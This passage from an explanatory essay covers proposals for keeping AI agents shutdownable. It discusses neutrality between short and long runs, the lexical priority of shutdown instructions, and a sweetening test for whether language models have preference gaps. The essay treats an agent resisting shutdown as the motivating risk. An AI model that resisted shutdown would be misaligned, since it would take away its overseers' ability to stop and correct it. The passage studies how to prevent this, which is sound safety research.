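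Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. This reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely, and he would rather stay free. The agent has no such preference between a shorter run and a longer one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Cullen and colleagues recognise that its designers may still regret the lost coins. They define usefulness in this way because an agent that always chose the longer run would have a preference that could lead it to resist shutdown. Accepting the loss leaves humans to decide when the agent stops, and how large a loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents would otherwise be to resist.

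Making neutrality robust may also be as hard as aligning an agent's goals with what people want, in which case neutrality would be a poor backstop. Thornley thinks it should be easier, because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

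### Giving shutdown absolute priority

In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon made a separate proposal that combines incomplete preferences with strict priorities, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their model, a human has incomplete preferences, which an AI assistant has to learn from her choices. They prove that the assistant will always remain under her supervision if she is fully rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it will remain under her supervision only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what she wants.

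Preference gaps matter because developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose between incomparable answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant that assumes her preferences are complete will infer from such reversals that she is less than fully rational, which can weaken its reasons for deferring to her. They conclude that the assistant's model of her preferences must allow for gaps.

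Benavoli and colleagues' solution to the shutdown problem relies on priorities. If the value of obeying a shutdown instruction is added to the value of the agent's task, a valuable enough task will outweigh it, so they give the instruction lexical priority. The agent first compares options by whether they respect the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Lexical priority violates the continuity axiom. The agent must also learn that the human wants it to shut down when she says so and keep running otherwise, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is hard to learn from preference data.

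Giving obedience to shutdown instructions strict priority over task performance is awkward when outcomes are uncertain. If the agent applies this priority to probabilities, it must choose a plan that does its task very badly over one that does it well, even if the bad plan lowers the chance of disobedience by only one in a billion. A designer could tell the agent to ignore differences below some threshold, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept.

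### Whether language models already have gaps

Whether existing language models have complete preferences is a separate question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, presenting each pair in both orders. To allow for inconsistent choices, they fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and a variance. They treated greater decisiveness as a form of completeness and found that larger models were more decisive.

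Decisiveness is weak evidence of completeness. A model that must answer "A" or "B" will choose something even if it has a gap, just as a person does, and it may choose the same option every time for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, such as a habit of picking the first one listed. If its answers are evenly split, we need sweetened options to tell indifference from a gap. If A is the egg and B the album, we would expect roughly the following choices:

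| Comparison | Indifferent between A and B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| A+ or A | Almost always A+ | Almost always A+ |
| B+ or B | Almost always B+ | Almost always B+ |
| A+ or B | Almost always A+ | Evenly split |
| B+ or A | Almost always B+ | Evenly split |

A statistical model that assigns a utility to every outcome can hide a gap. Suppose the language model chooses A+ over A 99 per cent of the time but splits evenly when either is paired with B. We can fit these choices closely by giving B a very large variance, as if the album's value varied greatly from one question to the next. Now suppose we add B+, and the language model chooses it over B 99 per cent of the time. Any fit with independent, normally distributed utilities must then split at least one of the three comparisons between an egg and an album by about 79 to 21 or more.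 If the language model's choices are close to even in all three, the fit fails, and a gap becomes a plausible explanation.

A sweetening test for a language model could therefore go as follows:

1. Find two options that the model chooses about equally often, whichever comes first and however the question is worded.
2. Check that it almost always chooses the improved version of each option over the plain one.
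3. Compare each improved option with the plain version of the other, in a fresh conversation each time.
4. Increase the improvements until the choices tip, which gives the width of the gap.

With 100 answers to each comparison, the standard error would be about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish an even split from 79 per cent. The test can't rule out that the model ranks similar options reliably and very different ones erratically. Experiments on people have the same problem. Letting the model say that it has no preference would help only a little, since its developers may have trained it to give balanced answers.

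The experiment by Cullen and colleagues came close to such a test, although they designed it for another purpose. The long-run coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short-run coin. An agent indifferent at one of these differences should have had a clear preference at the others, but the DReST language model's average neutrality was 0.97. At most about 7 per cent of the descriptions can therefore have scored below 0.5, the level at which the less common choice has a probability of 11 per cent. By the behavioural definition, this model had a gap between short and long runs. It acquired the gap from training on questions of the same kind, so the result doesn't show whether language models without such training have gaps.
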